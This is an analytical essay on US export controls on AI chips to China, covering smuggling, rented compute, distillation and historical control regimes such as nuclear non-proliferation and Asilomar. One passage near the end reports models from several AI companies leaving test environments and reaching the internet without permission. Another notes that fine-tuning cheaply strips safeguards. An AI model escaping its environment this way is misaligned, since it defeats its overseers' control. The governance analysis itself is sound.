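In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, so it is fair to judge these rules by how much delay they cause. Another BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out checks for chip factories and packaging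 companies to make on their customers. A few months earlier, analysts had found parts made by TSMC in a processor from Huawei, the Chinese company that American officials most wanted to stop from using TSMC's factories.

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. It would also have controlled model weights for the first time, but only for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also removed the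 control on weights.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration also changed its mind about which chips China could buy. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

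The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

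The screening seems to have been uneven. One approved buyer, New Matrix, was listed at an empty building near Beijing and had owners with ties to a restricted investment firm, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

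Few of the chips reached mainland China, however, because Beijing was holding them back. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government began approving deliveries case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

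Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. A few days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected no change in the policy of allowing sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. American officials treated fast computers much the same way in the 1990s.

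### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it estimated the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

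The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the smuggled share at about a fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The two groups also disagree about the total. Epoch's median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the institute expects China to have 1.7 million at the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' report. Any share calculated from such totals is rough, but both estimates of the smuggled share imply large-scale smuggling.

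Nvidia does not deal directly with many final buyers because it sells its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening and that no single company could stop it. On 23 November, the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others over the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on such companies.

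Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. This could make smuggling harder, though it cannot bring back the chips already in China. In late November, the Indian newspaper Jagran relayed a Washington Post report that traders in Shenzhen were openly selling banned chips, some from the Blackwell generation.

### Rented chips

For four years, Chinese companies could rent many of the chips they could not buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that a data centre exports nothing when a customer uses its computers from abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that compute rented abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply. It would have provided about half of the growth expected in 2027.

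The bureau closed much of this gap in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. It also covers access through an intermediary and chips that a data centre already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

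The rule immediately led Moonshot, a Beijing AI developer, to give up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае*, a Russian-language summary of press reports. But the rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act without one.

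### Shortages that Chinese developers admit

Company leaders have little reason to exaggerate a shortage to their own investors. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts in late 2026 that the company's model training would slow. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said his company's compute shortage could worsen over the next two years. Both companies probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Mint expects smaller developers without stockpiles or other income to suffer more.

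Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months. If it lost all its compute abroad, the gap between releases could grow to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Its rival Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model. The new rule can explain only part of that delay, because training was already running late when the rule took effect on 19 November.

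Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. It is keeping the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of the mainland to make companies buy Chinese chips. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so those chips amount to roughly a third of the institute's estimate for China's total compute. Access to Russian jet engines may once have made developing a Chinese engine less urgent, and Beijing seems determined not to let that happen with chips.

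### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released R1, which roughly matched a leading OpenAI model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built, had used 2,048 H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

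The reported cost left out earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek's success partly reflected a badly chosen threshold. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The controls may also have encouraged developers in China to use compute more efficiently. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that limited access to compute is one reason Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

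### China's own chips

China can design AI chips but cannot yet make enough good ones. David Feith, who favours strict controls, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute as the United States that year. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is expanding slowly because it has trouble getting advanced tools. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

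Lithography may take longest. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, some of whom had worked for ASML, had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. The former ASML workers seem to have brought their skills with them, as Samuel Slater did with spinning machines.

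Chinese chips are nonetheless winning customers at home. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of that market in 2028. A country that shuts out imports can reach 90 percent while making few chips, so this forecast is weak evidence of how much compute China will have.

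Huang has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Tennent made much the same argument in 1841 about British machinery and workshops in continental Europe. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* counters that H200 sales would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chipmaking. Beijing has recently continued to promote Chinese chips while American ones are held up at the border, which supports the paper's second point.

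### How capability spreads without chips

Developers learn a lot from published research. Google employees published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Companies have since become more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI published the architecture of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods still spread when staff change employers or when two companies have the same idea.

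Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an *open-weight model*, change it and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. Meta released Llama 2 this way in 2023. Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, now make many of the strongest open-weight models, and American export controls do not restrict what they publish.

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It requires only access to the better model, and companies sell such access to millions of users. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected attempts to extract training data, possibly by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Chinese companies denied this or did not comment, and Moonshot attributes the gains in its latest model to a new architecture. American developers have tightened their defences. Chan told VOA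 that tighter defences would slow minor updates first, whereas losing rented chips would do more harm to flagship models, which need long initial training runs.

Model weights can also be leaked or stolen. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week copies were online. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single portable drive. The Soviet Union stole plans for the atomic bomb but still had to spend years building factories, whereas a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately. Chip controls limit how many copies the thief can run at once.

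### Falling compute needs

Even without stealing a model, a developer needs less compute each year to match an older one. Suppose training a model to a given capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a developer runs H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed.

| | Compute needed | H100s needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 |
| In three years, if needs fall threefold a year | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 |
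| In three years, if needs fall sixfold a year | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 |

The November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent a Chinese company the equivalent of about 750 H100s without a licence. The capability would be achievable within that allowance in a little over two years at the faster rate, and in about three and a half at the slower one. The 1990s limits on computers became outdated because machines got faster, but this limit could become outdated even if chips stopped improving.

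The true rate is uncertain. For image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that compute needs halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that compute needs halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A sixfold yearly fall is therefore faster than their study supports, although they did not measure gains from newer ways of refining a model after its initial training. Past rates may also not hold for future models.

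### Why the leader gains too

Pilz and colleagues say this progress has an *access effect*, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, where each developer gets better performance from the same budget. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a leader that still uses 10^26 FLOP in three years' time will get a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. By the time followers reach the leader's old level of performance, the leader has a better model.

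In practice leaders also increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap. But in tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, the leader stops improving and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first and others to acquire them later. If a follower's model can help someone make a weapon, the leader's better model does not remove that danger, though it may help build defences.

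### How far behind the followers are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026, Mint put Chinese developers around six months behind American ones, counting both open-weight and closed models. These figures depend heavily on the tests used, and a developer that distils a rival's model may do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to up to nine months.

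Chinese developers would probably have trailed American companies even without the controls, because the American companies had more money and an earlier start, so the lag does not show how long the controls have delayed them. If the lag does grow to nine months, the extra three will be hard to attribute to the chip rules alone, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation over the same period.

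Supporters of the controls have not agreed on how long a delay they want. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before slowing its own AI development. Several had told her that stricter export controls would make a slowdown easier to accept, but none could give a clear figure.

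## Why the controls weakened, and where they held

Supporters of the chip controls cannot say how much delay they want, and historians can rarely say how much delay earlier controls achieved.

| Case | What governments controlled | Main instrument | How long it held | Time bought | How it ended or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | Machines and skilled workers | Bans on export and emigration | 1696–1843 in law, with leaks throughout | At most 21 years for American water-powered cotton spinning | Repeal |
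| Atomic secrecy | Bomb design and uranium ore | Secrecy and ore purchases | Until 1949 | Unknown; spying probably cut it by one to two years | Theft, Soviet research, poorer ore |
| International ownership | Uranium mines and plants | Proposed treaty | Never in force | None | Talks failed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons and material | Treaty, inspections, export licences | Since 1970 | Probably years for several states; no agreed figure | In force; North Korea left, Iran restricts inspectors |
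| Jet engines | Engines and how to make them | Export licences and secrecy | Months for the Nene, decades for modern fighter engines | Refusing the Nene might have bought two years | Approved sales, copying, China's own development |
| Missiles | Large rockets, drones and parts | Suppliers' guidelines | Since 1987 | No overall estimate | In force; outsiders sell, and the United States makes exceptions |
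| Computers and encryption | Fast machines, machine tools, ciphers | Allied vetoes and export licences | CoCom 1949–1994; strict encryption limits until 2000 | No agreed estimate | Obsolete limits, CoCom's end, relaxed rules |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The weapons themselves | Treaties, with inspectors only for chemicals | Since 1975 (biological) and 1997 (chemical) | No estimate | In force, with violations |
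| AI chips | Chips and chipmaking machines | Export licences | Since 2022 | Unknown; Chinese models trail by about six months, for several reasons | In force, with smuggling and frequent changes |

The few figures are weak evidence. The 21-year figure is an upper limit, and the two-year figure for the Nene comes from ministers criticising their predecessors. The reasons the controls weakened are better documented, and most controls weakened for several reasons at once.

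### How outsiders got the technology

A control that depends on a technology having a single source fails when others invent it independently. Whittle and von Ohain each had a jet engine running in 1937, and foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics. So far nobody has independently matched ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines; the Chinese prototype depended partly on former ASML engineers.

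Skilled people also carried cotton spinning to Rhode Island and rocket engineering to China. How much they help depends on how their new employer uses them. The Soviet Union kept many of its captured German rocket engineers apart from its own rocket work.

Theft gave the Soviet Union a tested bomb design and Pakistan its centrifuge drawings. It helped China much less with jet engines, which depend more on tacit knowledge.

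Some buyers found a substitute for the scarce input. The Soviet Union used lower-grade uranium ore, and computer users linked ordinary machines into clusters. China has had more trouble replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory.

### How governments loosened their own rules

Exporters press for looser rules because controls reduce their sales, while much of the danger from those sales falls on others. Manchester machine makers did so in the 1820s, American computer makers in 1993 and Nvidia in recent years. Nobody had a comparable trade in chemical weapons to defend. Chemical companies lobbied over the 1993 treaty, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes them as seeking limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

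Disagreement among allies weakened CoCom and eventually ended it. Britain's machinery bans needed no ally's consent, yet they leaked anyway.

Thresholds lose their effect when technology improves or when makers design around them. Faster computers made American limits on computer speed outdated, and chip makers designed around the 2022 limits on AI chips. An 1899 agreement banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without breaking its wording, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoids the problem by covering lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power.

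Governments also make exceptions for friends, as the nuclear suppliers did for India and the United States has done for its drone customers. But refusing friends does not always work. The McMahon Act cut off even Britain from American nuclear information, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, so an agreement can survive even after the other side stops complying. The mild response to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s fits this argument better than the threats and penalties that Syria faced.

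Finally, governments repeal controls when the danger proves smaller or the cost greater than they thought. Britain freed machinery exports largely because of the cost to its machine makers, and American companies' lost sales helped end the strict encryption limits. But repeal does not always mean the danger has shrunk. The United States dropped its limits on South Korean missiles after the threat from North Korea grew.

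### The Asilomar pause on gene splicing

Genetic engineering provides a good example of controls that were justifiably repealed. In the 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

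In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, enabling them to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The group had no legal power, but researchers seem to have complied.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while others needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

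Researchers then tested the danger. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved poor at colonising the gut. When scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. The funder relaxed its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, but it still specially reviewed some risky work, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

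The experiments measured the danger directly. This gave stronger grounds for relaxing the rules than a lack of accidents alone would have, because the precautions might have prevented accidents. By contrast, American officials relaxed the limits on computer speed even though the danger remained.

Asilomar also had advantages that other controls lacked. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and their scientists feared stricter laws if they did nothing. The conference set aside deliberate misuse while the Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme.

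### Whether all controls erode in the end

Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) claims that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology. That standard is very demanding, since a single North Korean bomb is enough to fail it. The related claim that every control eventually erodes is almost impossible to refute because it sets no date, so its defenders can always say that a surviving regime has not failed yet.

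Simple arithmetic seems to support them. If a regime has the same chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is:

chance of survival = (1 − *p*)^*t*

This falls towards zero for any *p* above zero. At 2 percent a year, about half of all regimes last 35 years and 13 percent last a century. At 10 percent, half fail within seven years. But the same formula would apply to companies or constitutions, so eventual failure is not specific to technology.

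The yearly risk may also change. If it started at 2 percent and fell by a twentieth each year, about two-thirds of regimes would never fail. Growing stigma and the loss of skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe might both lower the risk. Cheaper tools would raise it, as they did for centrifuges. Nine cases are too few to show which pattern is typical.

A control is better judged by how long it delays a weapon and what people do with that time. A delay can become prevention if the government seeking the weapon loses interest. If that government has a 5 percent chance of giving up each year, a ten-year delay gives it about a 40 percent chance of giving up during that time. Argentina abandoned its Condor missile as its finances and foreign policy changed. Stalin, however, did not lose interest in the bomb between 1945 and 1949, and the United States did not use those years to reach a settlement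 with him.

### Restraint that nobody notices

Failed controls attract more attention than successful ones, so the historical record overstates how often controls fail. If 30 of 100 controls fail, and historians write about every failure but only one success in five, then 30 of the 44 controls they describe, or 68 percent, will be failures.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember new weapons more readily than abandoned ones. By his count, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Even an imaginary ban can work, as it did in England, where for centuries people did not pursue mechanised sawmills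 because they wrongly believed that Parliament had prohibited them.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, though he says many need more study. The examples in his essay include some that had other causes. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and officials dropped other projects over cost or bureaucratic rivalry. Maas also compiled the list by looking for restraint, so it has its own selection bias and cannot show how often restraint succeeds.

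AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. It looks for people or organisations that could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases:

- Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The potential value is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
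- Some countries gave up nuclear power after local protests grew into national movements.
- Ethics rules discouraged vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The estimated cost during the Covid-19 pandemic was 100,000 to a million lives.

The vaccine case shows that successful restraint can do great harm. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* says it is unclear who could have captured the value, so the incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Asilomar fits the project's conclusions that social norms discourage a technology most strongly when enforceable rules back them, and that scientists have unusual influence early on.

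### When inspection reveals too much

Three theories try to explain why rivals can agree to control some technologies but not others. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus on inspection. In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period the secret programme has a probability *λ* of succeeding. If it does not succeed, monitoring exposes it with probability *τ*. The programme costs *k*, and success brings a gain *G*. The agreement rewards the first state with up to *S*, which it loses once the other side discovers the programme or the finished weapon. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if:

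[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With invented values of 0.2 for *λ*, 10 for *G*, 0.5 for *k* and 3 for *S*, monitoring must have at least a 37.5 percent chance of exposing a programme that has not yet succeeded.

But inspectors also learn about a state's defences, and beyond some level of access the watching state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at 30 percent in the example, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, enough monitoring could make a deal work however strong the temptation to cheat.

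Iraq is one of their main cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this kind of problem by using a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

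The theory fits Soviet objections to Baruch's survey and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. It fits Stalin's choice less well, because it assumes a rival can offer concessions worth as much as the weapon, and Stalin may not have accepted any such offer. The theory also explains little about one-sided export bans such as Britain's, because they involve no agreement with the target.

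### Telling civil from military use

Vaynman and Volpe argue that some technologies make this problem worse than others. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when armies and industry use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe applied this argument to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
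|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Long-range rockets became easier to control when their military and space uses diverged. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, and the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits without inspectors.

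A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The theory explains well why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. But it also implies that the convention should hardly exist, since it covers a technology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support because its lack of verification left it flawed, which makes the theory hard to refute. They also leave out propulsion, cryptology, microprocessors and manufacturing methods, so they have not tested the theory on four of the nine cases: British machinery, jet engines, computers and encryption, and AI chips.

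### Which weapon bans lasted

In their survey for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth say governments are more likely to keep a ban on a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. It also helps if the rule is simple, states can check compliance, and few countries have to agree.

The survey lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It rates 29 as at least partly successful, six as failures, three as short-lived and three as having collapsed after the Cold War, and gives no verdict on the other three. This is evidence against the idea that restraint nearly always fails, although some of the bans covered things that few states wanted, such as weapons on the moon. Some of the ratings have become outdated since 2022, because New START has expired and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty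 against land mines.

Complete bans generally lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, a submarine was supposed to surface and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could attack a surfaced submarine. Britain and Germany also avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940.

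Fear of retaliation mattered more than a rule's legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The chemical weapons ban fits this account well, but the Soviet biological programme does not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits awkwardly, since it has restrained the most powerful weapon. CNAS attributes this restraint to the difficulty of building a bomb, but Kemp's evidence on centrifuges counts against that explanation for the treaty's later record.

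The theories also differ in what counts as success. Vaynman and Volpe count the control of anti-satellite weapons as a failure because negotiations produced no treaty. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a Cold War success because they think both superpowers held back without one. That restraint was only partial, since both had tested such weapons, but a count of signed agreements would leave it out.

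## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

People have compared AI with fire, electricity and contact with aliens, but nuclear weapons have become the most influential comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She sorted them by the problem they address:

- How scientists and governments handle a new technology in its first years. These works mostly study the period from the discovery of fission to the Baruch Plan.
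- How rival states can manage a race and avoid war.
- Which treaties and international bodies could govern AI.
- How a country can make AI safe at home. Some of these works borrow a principle from nuclear power regulation, under which developers must show that certain risks stay below set limits.

Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology against critics who say the two differ too much for it to help, arguing that many of its uses don't depend on their being alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, and failed plans serve as warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept rules that lock in one country's lead. Because statesmen once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium mines, people can also propose something equally drastic for AI without seeming naive.

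Hatz's sample could hardly have shown that the comparison is useless, because she left out works that discuss it without making recommendations. But some of the works do contain lessons from the comparison that nuclear history alone would not suggest. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of arms races with features of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

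### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on controlling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Easier than for most software, harder than for nuclear material |
| Product | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model | Harder |
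| Developers | States | Mostly private companies | Harder, though states can regulate companies |
| Economic value | Mainly electricity | Uses in almost every industry | Harder |
| Visible danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass deaths so far | Harder |
| Strategic value | Even a few old bombs change a state's position | Better models keep adding to the advantage | Disputed |

The sharpest disagreement is about inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, doubt most of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons but consider it fortunate that both need physical inputs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. It cites chip smuggling and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up.

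Bomb material is less naturally scarce than this argument suggests. The Soviet Union managed with poor ore, and Kemp thinks nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge. Bomb material is scarce mainly because producing it takes difficult work that other governments watch for, and the same is true of advanced chips. Two stronger objections are that developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of performance, and that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

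Hardly anyone disputes that AI models are easier to copy than bombs. In this respect they are more like the encryption programs of the 1990s, except that the largest models need many chips to run. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it on a little more data.

Private companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) contrasts how armies guard nuclear weapons with the AI business, which depends on spreading its product quickly and widely. But governments do regulate private makers of aircraft and medicines, and the Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero cite, makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

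Restricting AI would cost the economy more than restricting nuclear technology did. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry, and the same model can serve good and bad ends. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) give the example of researchers who used an AI system to find 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX.

Klyman and Piliero think the line between civilian and military uses is much clearer for nuclear technology than for AI. The United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to let partners run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium themselves. But the line is clear only where countries accept those terms. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done nearly two-thirds of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium.

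A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that AI has not had an equivalent of Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. According to the essay, such incidents probably cannot sustain political pressure for oversight, because they have done no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

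A disaster may be neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Biologists paused gene splicing in 1974 before anyone had been hurt. Truman and Stalin failed to agree on controls for the atomic bomb in 1946, even though it had destroyed two cities the year before.

AI Frontiers describes the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because a state either has them or does not, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. This makes a cap harder to negotiate, because neither side reaches a point where it has enough. But it can make a delay more useful, because a country that stays two years ahead in AI keeps an advantage even after its rival acquires the older models, as Rolls-Royce hoped to do with jet engines. That advantage gives little protection if the older models can already help someone make a weapon. AI Frontiers accepts that *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses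 human intelligence, might give its first developer a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

### An inspection agency

In spring 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

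Critics of an IAEA for AI object that IAEA inspectors account for solid material at known plants, while software is spread widely, changes quickly and leaves little to measure. The IAEA has also struggled to enforce its rules, for example in Iran and North Korea. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) answers the first objection by basing the system on computing power, which would give inspectors buildings and machines to check. Countries would require reports on how data centres are used, and an International AI Agency would monitor the national systems. Inspectors would still depend on governments to punish violations, as the IAEA does.

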